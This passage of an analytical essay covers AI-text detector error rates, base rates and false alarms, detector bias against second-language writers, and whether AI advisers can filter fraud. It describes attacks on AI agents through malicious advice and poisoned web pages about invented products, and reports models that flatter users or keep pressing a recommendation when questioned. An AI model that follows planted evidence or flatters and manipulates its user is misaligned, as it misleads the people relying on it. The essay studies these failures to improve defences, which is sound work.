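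Miyachi and Uys found that newer versions of BitMind's detector did better than an older one on generators the older one had not been trained on, with the AUROC for video rising from 0.86 to 0.94. But the newer versions may have been trained on those generators, so this is evidence that updates help, not that a detector can stay accurate without them.

A stronger test would use a detector completed before the new generators existed. Independent organisers could store a copy in January and test it in July on fakes from every major generator released in between, after sending the clips through popular social media sites and phone networks. As with text, they would need far more real examples than the 271 in DF26, including some that phones had sharpened with AI. If the stored copy caught nearly as many of the July fakes as the January ones at the same false positive rate, and later copies did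 as well on later generators, detectors would be learning something that still identifies fakes as generators change. The organisers should publish the result for each generator separately, because a criminal can choose the one whose fakes the detector misses most often.

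## What small error rates do over thousands of items

Even a detector that passed such a test could be a poor filter for one person. How far she can trust its warnings depends on both its error rates and the share of her mail that is harmful, which may be very small.

### Two filters with the same error rates

Suppose each of two filters catches 90% of what it looks for and wrongly flags 0.5% of everything else. The first looks for AI text on web pages, and 24% of the pages contain some. Among 10,000 pages, it flags 2,160 of the 2,400 with AI text and 38 of the 7,600 without, so about 98% of its flags are correct.

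The second filter screens for targeted deception, meaning messages designed to fool this particular reader. Nobody knows how common these are, so the rate used here, 1 item in 10,000, is an assumption. Among 10,000 items, the filter will probably flag the one attack but also about 50 harmless items, so under 2% of its flags will be correct.

Bayes' rule gives the general answer. If $b$ is the base rate, $d$ the share of harmful items that the filter catches and $f$ its false positive rate, then

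$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)f}$$

A flag is equally strong evidence in both cases because it multiplies the odds by $d/f$, or 180. For AI text, the odds rise from about 1:3 to about 57:1. For targeted deception, they rise from 1:9,999 to only about 1:56.

Over a year, the reader's 73,000 items would include about seven attacks. The filter would miss 0.7 of them on average, so there is about a one in two chance that at least one gets through. It would also raise about 365 false alarms, or about one a day, compared with one real warning about every eight weeks.

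If a developer tested the second filter on equal numbers of attacks and harmless messages, 99.4% of its flags would be right. That figure would be correct for the test but almost useless for estimating how many flags would be right in a reader's own inbox.

### What better error rates would change

The table keeps the reader's 73,000 items and seven attacks and varies the filter.

| Attacks caught | False positive rate | False alarms a year | Share of flags that are right | Chance that at least one attack gets through |
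|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 365 | 1.8% | 52% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 365 | 1.9% | 7% |
| 90% | 0.05% | 36 | 15% | 52% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 7 | 47% | 52% |
| 50% | 0.01% | 7 | 33% | 97% |
| 82% | 4% | 2,920 | 0.2% | 73% |

The last row uses the error rates that Epoch AI measured for Originality.ai on human writing and on AI imitations of it. Those rates are for detecting AI-written text, and a filter for detecting deception could do better or worse.

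A filter that catches more attacks makes the reader safer, but its warnings are hardly more reliable. For at least half of its warnings to be correct, a filter that catches 90% of attacks can wrongly flag no more than about 1 harmless item in 11,000.

The reader can also raise the base rate by having the filter check fewer items. Suppose 2% of her items, or 1,460 a year, ask for money, a password or some other risky action, and all seven attacks are among them. If the filter checks only these, it raises about 7 false alarms a year instead of 365, and nearly half its flags are correct. The improvement would probably be smaller in practice, because an honest request for money looks more like fraud than a holiday photograph does. The filter would also not check messages from someone faking a friendship until that person asked for something.

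### Errors that come together

The one in two chance assumes that the misses are independent. If all seven attacks come from one criminal who reuses a disguise, the filter may catch them all or miss them all. The average number missed is still 0.7, but the reader now faces a 10% chance that all seven arrive. False alarms can cluster too. Spread over hundreds of senders, the 365 would block a message or so from each, but if they all fall on three people, the reader may lose touch with all three.

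Correlated errors also reduce the benefit of a second filter. Suppose she acts only when two filters with these error rates both flag an item. If their errors are independent, false alarms fall from 365 a year to about 2, but the pair catches only 81% of attacks. If their false positives have a correlation of just 0.1, false alarms fall only to 38.

Visokay and colleagues, who studied AI text on the web, measured how often Binoculars and open Pangram, a freely available model from Pangram's maker, make the same errors. On 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, both detectors wrongly flagged the same 5,278 pages, close to the 5,422 expected if their errors were independent. But they tended to miss the same AI texts, with a correlation of 0.27 on one test collection. If two filters each missed 10% of attacks with that correlation, 3.4% would get past both, compared with 1% if their misses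 were independent.

Pangram's commercial detector overlapped more with its open relative, missing 36% of the AI texts that open Pangram missed but only 4% of those that open Pangram caught. A second opinion is therefore more useful from a different kind of detector, and is likely to help more with false alarms than with misses.

### How much of the web contains AI text

The 24% in the first example comes from the same study, published in October 2026. Visokay and colleagues used Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies a large part of the web. They sampled 20,000 domains (registered site addresses) from each of 71 snapshots dated January 2019 to August 2026, then sampled pages within those domains. They included every domain in the best-connected of their six tiers, because a random sample would have contained very few of them. After they excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters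 of text, 5.1 million pages from 505,974 domains remained.

They estimate that 22.9% to 24.4% of such pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The two least central tiers account for about four fifths of the increase since December 2021.

| Kind of page | Share with AI text, August 2026 |
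|---|---|
| Most central sites | 11.6% |
| Least central sites | 27.5% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% |
| Under 150 words | 15.2% |

These gaps mostly remained when the researchers compared otherwise similar pages. A filter's base rate therefore depends on what its owner reads. The first filter's flags would be right about 96% of the time on the most central sites and 92% on .gov pages.

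The 24% is a poor guide to the reader's messages, because Common Crawl doesn't cover inboxes or apps and misses much of social media. The figure also includes old pages along with new ones. Visokay and colleagues cite a study that found AI text in about 35% of newly archived English pages by mid-2025.

### Correcting the count

The detectors used for this estimate were much less accurate than the filters in the example. Visokay and colleagues ran open Pangram on every page and Binoculars on pages containing English, after setting each to flag 1% of the human-written text in standard test collections. They then measured how often the detectors wrongly flagged real web pages, using the 30 snapshots from before 2022. The web contained very little text from language models then, so nearly every flag had to be an error.

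Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages from that period and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. The errors clustered on particular sites, which suggests that the detector was responding more to site templates (perhaps menus and other repeated wording) than to the prose. A threshold set on clean test passages couldn't account for the effect of templates.

As a check, the researchers ran Pangram's commercial detector on 20,100 of these old pages. It flagged 2, and neither was among the 1,593 that the open model had flagged. This is good evidence that the open model's flags were errors rather than early AI text.

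Once researchers know a detector's error rates, they can correct its count. If it flags a share $F$ of all pages, the simplest estimate of the share that really contain AI text is

$$\frac{F - f}{d - f}$$

Suppose a detector flags 250 pages out of 1,000, catches 72% of AI text and wrongly flags 4.5% of human text. The estimated share of AI pages is (25 − 4.5)/(72 − 4.5), or about 30%. This is higher than the 25% flagged because the detector misses more AI pages than it wrongly flags human ones.

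Visokay and colleagues' statistical model is a more elaborate version of this. It lets the false positive rate vary with a page's language, length, tier and type of domain, allows for some change after 2021, and includes the uncertainty about error rates in the final range. The detection rate is the weakest input. Nobody has labelled which web pages are AI-written, so the rate has to come from test collections. The only suitable collection for languages other than English contained AI text from 2023-era models, and open Pangram caught just 36% of that text.

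The fitted model also implies that Binoculars did no better than chance on many web pages, so the estimate depends mainly on open Pangram. The real uncertainty is probably wider than the published range of 1.5 points. Pangram gave the researchers free use of its commercial detector but had no say in the research.

### One page at a time

In the example of 1,000 pages, about 31 of the 250 flags are wrong and the detector misses about 85 AI pages. A researcher can estimate the total number of AI pages by subtracting 31 from 250 and adding 85, without knowing which pages were misclassified. A filter can't use this correction because it has to classify each page separately.

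In October 2026, days after awarding the Caine Prize for African Writing, the organisers put the winning story under review because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI, and the question was unresolved when Visokay and colleagues described the case. To estimate the probability that the story was AI-generated, the organisers would need to know how often the detector wrongly flags similar literary fiction and how many entrants use AI. They can't get either figure from the detector's average false positive rate.

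Courts have a similar difficulty. American federal judges consider a method's known or potential error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence. Mikros (2025), in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, calls for validation that measures error and bias across diverse groups of writers.

### Who gets flagged by mistake

In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven widely used AI detectors on essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English-language exam. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays as AI-generated but classified essays by American eighth-graders almost perfectly, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which reprints the study. The TOEFL essays that every detector flagged had unusually low perplexity, meaning that a language model could easily predict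 their wording.

The researchers then asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays' vocabulary more like a native speaker's, and the detectors flagged far fewer of them, even though AI had now edited them. Simplifying the vocabulary of the American essays led the detectors to flag more of them. *False Positive Risk in AI Detection of L2 Academic Writing* (2026) similarly suggests that academic prose in a second language has recurring features that make it predictable.

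The best detectors have improved a great deal since then. Pangram reports that its detector wrongly flags 0.02% of longer texts by second-language writers, compared with 1.4% for its rival Turnitin. Turnitin's rate for native writers was almost the same, at 1.3%. Pangram has a product to sell, but there is some independent support. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* found few false positives overall and no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants or people who had taken English tests more often than others.

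Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 free detectors on writing by non-native speakers that a professional editing service had received between 2018 and 2022. False positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Human editing of the same documents raised one detector's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered another's from 17% to 8%. The researchers used a single threshold for all 13, which probably explains some of the most extreme rates.

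Other groups may be at risk, though the evidence is weaker. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) reports that a detector flagged 1.9% of posts from Reddit forums for autistic people and 1.5% from comparable general forums. The detector dates from 2019, and the researchers could only infer who was autistic from where people posted. The paper also cites a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers.

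Detectors can also fail a group by missing AI text written in its style. In *BAID*, Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025) tested four open detectors on more than 200,000 samples and found particularly low detection rates for text from underrepresented groups. A filter with this weakness would protect people less if their friends write in those styles, because an impostor would imitate those friends.

A low average error rate can still place a large burden on one person. Suppose a woman's filter wrongly flags 0.5% of her messages overall but 5% of those from a cousin who writes English as a second language. If he sends her 200 messages a year, she will miss about ten of them, and he may think she is ignoring him.

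### How people respond to frequent false alarms

Someone who gets 56 false alarms for every real one will probably stop taking the alarms seriously. Hospital staff call this alarm fatigue. Patient monitors sound so often for harmless reasons that nurses may respond late or switch them off.

If the reader started ignoring half her warnings, a filter that catches 90% of attacks would protect her from only 45% of them, and about four attacks a year would get through instead of 0.7. A filter that caught only 60% of attacks but wrongly flagged just 0.01% of harmless items would give her about a dozen warnings a year. If she checked every one, only about three attacks would get through. The filter that catches fewer attacks could therefore protect her better. It is uncertain how quickly people would tire of a personal AI filter, but this may depend on how much work each warning causes.

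She would still have a good reason to keep checking, however. Suppose each check takes ten minutes, which she values at $5, and that whenever a warning is correct, the check exposes an attack that would otherwise have fooled her. With 1.8% of warnings correct, checking is worthwhile if a successful attack would cost her more than about $280, though it would take her about 62 hours a year.

### Blocking, labelling and ranking

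A warning that is right 1.8% of the time may justify a phone call to the bank, but it is a poor reason to delete a message. Blocking makes sense only if letting an attack through would do at least 56 times as much harm as losing an honest message. That may be true when the honest message is a shop's newsletter, but not when it is a hospital test result. The reader also can't see which honest messages were blocked, and so can't correct the filter.

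The filter for AI text makes far fewer mistakes, but using it to block text would also be a bad idea, because it would block her dishwasher manual.

She can still read a labelled message and compare it with things the filter may not know, such as whether she ordered a parcel. But she may treat a weak warning as a strong one. In the admissions study, officers gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for the essays' quality and for whether AI had really written them. About half of the essays were AI-written, and GPTZero agreed with 68% of the officers' suspicions. If only a tenth of the essays had been AI-written, about 19% of the suspicions of equally good judges would have been right.

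A more accurate label would give the odds, for example "about 1 in 57 messages with this warning is an attack". The filter would have to estimate those odds from the reader's own mail. A missing label also affects what she believes. In the experiment, labels on AI images made people more willing to believe false claims that came with human-made images. On average, a message that the filter passes has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being an attack, but the messages it passes will include those that criminals have already tested against it.

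Ranking orders her items by score, so the filter doesn't need a threshold. If it wrongly scores an honest article as suspect, the article moves down the list and she may read it tomorrow. This works well for low-quality content, where a mistake wastes a minute or two of her time, but badly for fraud. A fake bank email in 180th place can still fool her if she reads that far, and a hospital appointment ranked that low may reach her too late.

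She could combine the three by blocking copies of confirmed frauds, labelling requests for money and ranking everything else. To set the filter up properly, she would need to know its error rates on mail like hers, but the published tests measure them on other people's writing.

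## Whether an AI adviser can be trusted to do the filtering

A filter that blocks frauds, labels requests for money and ranks everything else must judge whether a claim is true and what its sender wants. Detecting machine-written text is not enough. A general-purpose AI model can attempt these judgments because it can read a message, search the web and explain its verdict. Whether a reader should rely on it depends on how well it judges when someone is trying to mislead it, and whether it accurately reports what it found.

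### Capable models that follow bad advice

Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested what they call vigilance, the ability to decide which information to use and which to discard. Six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5, had to find a safe download among real websites that spread malware, pick the best offer from online listings that included a real scam, or choose the one code change that repaired a security flaw. An outside adviser, GPT-5, sent suggestions at every step. It had the right answer, and the researchers told it either to help the model or to steer the model away from that answer.

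Without advice, the models solved about 71% of the tasks. Helpful advice raised this to 91%, and malicious advice lowered it to about 31%. Even the most resistant model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, lost 28 percentage points.

The study by Robinson and colleagues shows that capable models can lack vigilance, but not whether more capable models will be more vigilant. They conclude that vigilance is largely separate from general performance, because success without advice only weakly predicted success under malicious advice (a correlation of 0.28, which could be chance). That conclusion seems too strong, because with 18 pairs of model and task, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. The six models also differed too little in skill for a good comparison, with average scores without advice between 67% and 74%.

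The researchers also asked the models to rate each suggested action from −1 (harmful to the task) to 1 (ideal). Malicious suggestions averaged −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54, so the models could usually tell them apart when asked, yet they often followed the malicious ones anyway. This is a problem for the parity argument, which depends on defenders using the abilities they have.

The researchers' remedy keeps the adviser's wording away from the model that judges it. One query extracts the recommended action, another rates that action without seeing the message, and a third chooses an action with no advice at all. The system follows the adviser only if the adviser's weight, $\lambda$, exceeds the model's own success rate. If $\lambda$ starts at 0.5, a first rating of $v$ changes it to

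$$\lambda = 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{4}\,v\,|v|$$

A model that succeeds 70% of the time alone would therefore need to rate a first suggestion above 0.89 before following it over its own choice. This caution recovered 36 of the roughly 41 points lost to malicious advice, but it lost 17 points when the advice was good. A simple warning that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18 points under malicious advice and lost 16 under good advice.

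A personal filter could borrow the idea by reducing a long, frightened-sounding email to "send $400 to this account" and having a separate copy of the model judge that request. The email's emotional pressure would no longer affect the judgment, but the filter might also discard the detail that shows the request is genuine.

### Checking claims

Web access seems to matter more for fact-checking than careful reasoning does. In *CommunityFact*, Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) built a test from Community Notes, the corrections that volunteers add to misleading posts on X. They turned notes from 2025 into 15,992 separate claims in five languages and tested ten models on the 3,578 most recent. They scored the models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for true and false claims.

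Grok 4.3 scored 54 when it answered directly from memory, 72 when it reasoned first and 84 when it could search the web. Search also raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 68 to 78. Reasoning without evidence lowered the scores of three models, including Gemini. Even a perfect fact-checker would have scored below 100, since the researchers agreed with only about 90% of the labels when they audited them. But corrections to some of these claims were probably online by the time of the test, which wouldn't be true of a rumour that started an hour ago.

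Audits of popular chatbots have been less encouraging. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading tools repeated false news claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that during that time developers made chatbots decline fewer questions and gave them web access, which improved some answers but led to more falsehoods in others. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put the rate for 11 chatbots at more than 28%. The audits covered different claims, so they don't establish a trend.

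NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports better results from a joint test with NewsGuard in July 2026. The testers asked six chatbots 30 questions about false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Half the questions were worded as if the story were true, such as one about why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time.

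They also failed less often than ordinary search results, which a reader without an AI adviser would probably use instead. A search counted as a failure if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the falsehood. But the AI summaries at the top of search pages failed more often than the links below them. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools make more errors when there are many dubious sources and few reliable ones. An attacker can try to create those conditions.

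### False claims planted in the sources

Attackers can target the adviser itself by writing pages and messages for an AI to read. In March 2026, a televised consumer investigation invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and posted fake reviews of it across the web. Several chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations.

Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) recreated this attack under controlled conditions in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*. They added 770 pages about invented brands to a collection of 72,039 real pages and asked ten AI agents for shopping advice. The false pages came in three levels. The first simply asserted that a product was good, the second placed the claim in a natural-looking guide or review, and the third added ratings, certificates and user feedback that seemed to support it. The table shows how often four of the agents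 endorsed an invented brand after seeing it, with and without a prompt warning them about poisoned pages.

| Agent | Bare claim | Apparent corroboration | Bare claim, with warning | Apparent corroboration, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | 52% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33% | 47% | 33% | 43% |
| Kimi K3 | 38% | 36% | 11% | 19% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59% | 65% | 55% | 47% |

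Each percentage comes from at most 120 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. Bi and colleagues also counted even weak phrases such as "worth considering" as endorsements. Still, even in the best result in the table, an agent endorsed a nonexistent product in one case out of nine.

The warning made agents check more. Across all ten agents, the share of cases in which an agent looked for and read new independent evidence rose from about 2% to 17%. This share was the same at all three levels, yet the warned agents endorsed the invented brand in 29% of cases at the first level and 39% at the third. Less checking therefore doesn't explain the higher rate at the third level. Bi and colleagues call this the corroboration trap. An agent that counts ten pages in favour of a product has learned very little if one person wrote them all.

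Letting two of the models reason before they answered cut their endorsements by 9 to 20 points. However, the protective warning raised the agents' computing use by about a quarter on average and made all ten slightly less helpful.

### Advice that pleases the user

Even if no attacker has tampered with an AI adviser, it can mislead its user by telling her what she wants to hear. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI that knows more about a political fact than the person it advises. Its objective includes both accuracy and how well off she feels, so it tilts its advice towards what she would like to believe.

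Egorov and Sonin find that a user who knows about the tilt can't fully correct for it, because the AI also makes its answers depend less on the facts. If the AI only added ten points to every estimate of a policy's success, she could subtract ten and lose nothing.

Suppose a reader supports a new tax, and the evidence is equally likely to show that it clearly works, probably works, probably fails or clearly fails. An honest adviser would use a different phrase for each case. A flattering one calls the tax "promising" in the first three cases and "mixed" in the last. A reader who knows this habit and hears "promising" correctly puts the chance that the evidence is favourable at two in three, but she can't tell whether the tax clearly works or probably fails. A reader who doesn't know the habit would take "promising" at face value, and in the model such readers become more polarised.

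In the paper's theory, people who already know more get more informative and less slanted advice, so those who most need an adviser get the worst advice. The distortion also matters most when a person's wishes and beliefs differ, as with someone who hopes the tax works but doubts it. The AI presumably has less reason to slant its answer for someone who already believes what she wants to believe. These results describe how such an AI would behave in theory, and the paper doesn't measure how much any real assistant flatters its users.

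### How far to follow a doubtful adviser

A reader who isn't sure whose side her adviser is on doesn't have to choose between obeying it and ignoring it. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, work out the best rule for someone who knows only the probability $\alpha$ that her adviser is aligned, meaning that it honestly reports what it knows. Otherwise it may say anything, and she plans for the most harmful thing it could say. She therefore chooses the rule that maximises

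$$\alpha \times (\text{payoff with an honest adviser}) + (1-\alpha) \times (\text{payoff with the most harmful one})$$

For a true-or-false question, the trust region is a range of probabilities around her initial estimate. If the adviser reports a probability inside the range, she accepts it. If the reported probability is outside the range, she uses the nearest end of the range instead. When $\alpha$ is below one half, the range shrinks to her initial estimate and she ignores the adviser.

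The right width for the range depends on the decision. The table shows the result for one simple case. In this case, she starts at 50% and has no other evidence, her penalty is the square of her error, and an honest adviser is equally likely to report any probability.

| Chance that the adviser is aligned | Reports she should accept as given |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | None |
| 60% | 45% to 55% |
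| 80% | 33% to 67% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

If an adviser that is 90% likely to be aligned reports that a message is 99% likely to be fraud, the recipient should act as if the probability were 76%. That is high enough to justify calling the bank, but perhaps not deleting the message unread.

When she has only two options, such as blocking and delivering, and no information of her own, the rule reduces to following all of the adviser's recommendations or none of them. When there are many possible answers, even an adviser that is unlikely to be aligned can be useful. If one of ten account numbers is genuine and she has no idea which, an adviser with a 20% chance of being aligned will name the right one at least 20% of the time, compared with 10% for a guess.

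But nobody can tell her what $\alpha$ is. A long record of good advice is weaker evidence of loyalty than it looks, because a disloyal adviser could behave well until the stakes were high, as in the earlier story of the politician and his AI.

### When other people can predict the adviser

A salesman who wants to know what advice a customer will get from a widely used AI system can consult the same system. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser who does this and adjusts his own advice to cancel the AI's influence.

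In their model, a person averages her first estimate with the recommendations she gets, giving more weight to the ones she trusts more. Suppose a buyer thinks a used car is worth $10,000, and a dealer wants her to settle on an estimate of $12,000. She gives the dealer's opinion the same weight as her own, and she gives her AI's opinion twice that weight. If the dealer expects her not to consult an AI, he says the car is worth $14,000, and she averages the two figures to get $12,000.

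Now suppose she surprises him by asking her AI, which also values the car at $10,000. Her estimate falls to

$$\frac{10{,}000 + 14{,}000 + 2 \times 10{,}000}{4} = 11{,}000$$

The AI has saved her $1,000. But if the dealer knows that she always asks it and can predict its answer, he says $18,000 instead, and her estimate goes back up to $12,000 even though the AI's advice is as good as before. If he thinks there is an even chance that she will ask, his best choice is to say $14,800. Her estimate is then $11,200 if she asks and $12,400 if she doesn't.

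The reader is therefore better protected when outsiders can't tell whether she will consult her AI or what it will say. An AI that used private information about her would be harder to predict. The example also assumes that she gives the dealer's opinion the same weight however high his figure is, but a real buyer might dismiss a figure of $18,000. A limit on extreme recommendations, like the one in Dworczak and Smolin's rule, would make the trick less effective.

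The same adjustment can help someone whose AI is wrong if the other adviser is honest, as when a doctor stresses a risk, expecting a chatbot to play it down. Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting game with 69 people, who gave their own first guess roughly a third of the weight when they saw advice from two AI sources. Some people never asked for the personal AI's advice when getting it took an extra step.

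### Arguing with a persuasive system

The reader is the last check on her adviser and may be a weak one. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation.

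The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After about eight more hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI, the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

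The AI's advantage appears to come from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The accuracy of the claims mattered much less. Listeners' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false (a correlation of 0.05), and people felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

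The effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Participants were paid to talk for about 15 minutes with a system instructed to persuade them. A filter should not have such instructions, but its user may talk to it every day.

Challenging the system may not help. *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* (Walsh) describes a study in which 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. When they questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 first gave more supporting statistics. If they persisted, it apologised and flattered them without changing its conclusion, then used a widening range of appeals to its credibility, to logic and to its rapport with them. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may respond differently.

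These studies suggest why it is hard for a user to check a persuasive adviser by questioning it. She judges each answer by how convincing it is, and the adviser can be convincing whether or not it is right. Suppose she is 75% sure that the adviser's verdict is right and asks it to defend that verdict. If it gives a convincing defence 95% of the time when it is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong, hearing one should raise her confidence only to 76%. If she rings the bank instead, and the bank confirms 95% of right verdicts and 10% of wrong ones, a confirmation should raise her confidence to about 97%.

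Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that he usually gets a better answer by asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again and summarise it. This may be consistent with the consultants' experience, because he asks the chatbot to return to its sources, whereas they prompted it to justify its answer. But the same chatbot still selects what he sees.

### Asking several advisers

Walsh recommends separate "judge agents" that criticise another system's output. A reader could similarly put each question to three AI advisers and go with the majority. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time.

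AI systems don't make independent errors, however, because they learn from much of the same text and search the same web. Suppose a falsehood in that shared material misleads all three advisers on 8% of questions, and each adviser also errs independently on about 2% of the rest. Each adviser's total error rate is then still 10%.

| Questions on which all advisers share an error | Majority of three wrong | Majority of nine wrong | Wrong when all three agree |
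|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% |
| 8% | 8.1% | 8.0% | 8.5% |

With an 8% shared error, adding two advisers reduces the error rate only from 10% to 8.1%, and adding six more barely lowers it further. The last column may matter most. Unanimity is strong evidence when errors are independent, but here it would reassure the reader even though about one unanimous verdict in twelve would be wrong.

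Stanford APARC, a research centre on the Asia-Pacific region, describes an experiment during the last week of Japan's February 2026 general election. Researchers asked five AI models from three companies which party various fictional voters should support. All five overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views, which the researchers attribute to the information the models could access. A voter who consulted all five might have mistaken their agreement for confirmation.

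She gains more from a second adviser that uses different evidence. The bank's own records or a newspaper editor who has spoken to witnesses would help, even if either is wrong more often than another chatbot.

### Visible sources and outside audits

If the adviser shows its sources, the reader can check them. When the testers asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, it attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had published no such report, and the story came from a video that impersonated it. Searching the magazine's website would have given readers reason to doubt the answer, but those who didn't check might have believed it more because it named a respected magazine. Meta AI didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

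A link doesn't show that the source supports the verdict. NPR cites research at Washington University in St. Louis that found the cited sources didn't support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) examines the related problem of models that can search the web but fail to use the evidence available to them. Sources would be more useful if the adviser quoted the passage it relied on and pointed out when several pages repeated the same original source.

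The reader can't check 200 verdicts a day, but she could check five chosen at random. If 10% of verdicts were wrong, she would find three or four errors a week and learn roughly how far to trust the rest. But random checks would almost never catch an attack that occurs once in 10,000 items.

Outsiders can test an AI adviser far more than its user can, and they don't have to rely on what the adviser says about itself. Egorov and Sonin suggest how an auditor could test for flattery even on questions where nobody knows the truth. The auditor would vary a user's stated preferences and stated beliefs separately. For example, one test account could present a user who likes a tax but doubts that it works, and another could present a user who dislikes the tax but expects it to work. The auditor can then use the differences between the answers to work out how strongly the AI responds to the facts.

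Audits go out of date quickly. After NPR shared its failed searches with Microsoft, those searches stopped producing an AI summary, and Google said it had already updated some of its responses. These changes help people who ask those particular questions, but they are little evidence of how the tools will handle the next false story. Google also objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal use. Auditors could reduce both problems by keeping their questions secret until the test, drawing many of them from real users' requests, and repeating the audit with new questions.

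### A trial with users under attack

None of these experiments measured whether a reader makes better decisions with an adviser than without one, which is what matters most to her. Robinson and colleagues and Bi and colleagues tested AI agents with no user present. Hackenburg and colleagues measured people's opinions, but they used AI to persuade people, not to filter persuasive content for them.

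A trial could randomly give half of its participants an AI adviser and leave the others with their usual habits and a search engine. Everyone would judge the same mix of messages and claims, including honest bank notices, frauds and newsletters that mislead by omission. Independent attackers who had studied the adviser would write some of the messages and plant pages supporting them in a closed copy of the web. The organisers would count the frauds that participants believed and the honest messages that they rejected. Participants wouldn't learn which answers were right until the end, since users rarely find out in ordinary life.

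The organisers should report ordinary and attacked items separately. Suppose the adviser raised people's accuracy on ordinary items from 70% to 85% but lowered it on attacked ones from 60% to 50%. If every mistake counted equally, people would be better off with the adviser unless attackers had targeted more than 60% of their items. If a mistake on an attacked item did 100 times as much harm as one on an ordinary item, people would be worse off once attackers had targeted more than about 1.5%.

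Such a trial would need about 1,350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that an adviser cut the share who fell for a fraud from 10% to 7%, if each participant faced one attempt. It should also include a third group that has no AI and follows one fixed rule, such as ringing back before sending any money. If that group did as well as the people with the adviser, the rule could give people the same protection against fraud without an AI.

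## Whether more resources buy a lasting lead

Anyone, at any income, can follow a rule like calling back before sending money. Most other defences require money or organisation, so a wealthy or well-organised group might keep its own information reliable while other people's gets worse. That lead would last only if the group kept losing less than other people did as attackers improved and ordinary users got better filters.

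### What ordinary users have

People who don't pay for protection get whatever each platform offers. The table shows the main options in late 2026. By then, "slop" had become the usual name for low-quality AI content.

| Service | What users get | What it relies on | Effect on the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest | A control for each of nine categories, such as art and health | Metadata and classifiers | Less AI content |
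| TikTok | A five-level slider, still in testing | Creators' labels, signed records, watermarks | Less AI content, or more |
| LinkedIn | A button for reporting slop | Classifiers tuned with members' reports | Less slop from outside the member's network |
| Substack | A scan of one text at a time | Pangram's detector | None |
| YouTube | Labels | Creators' disclosures, metadata, watermarks, automatic detection | None |
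| Instagram, Facebook, X | No dedicated setting | The user's own feedback on posts | Perhaps fewer similar posts |

None of these controls removes all AI content. Engadget's *You can block AI slop and spam on these social media platforms* explains that complete blocking may be impossible because files can lose their labels and metadata. Thubron's *TikTok is adding a slider to avoid AI junk* reports that TikTok is trying to reduce this problem with invisible watermarks that only TikTok can read. TikTok adds them to videos made with its own tools and to uploads that arrive with a signed record. A video from another company's generator gets no watermark if it lost its signed record before upload.

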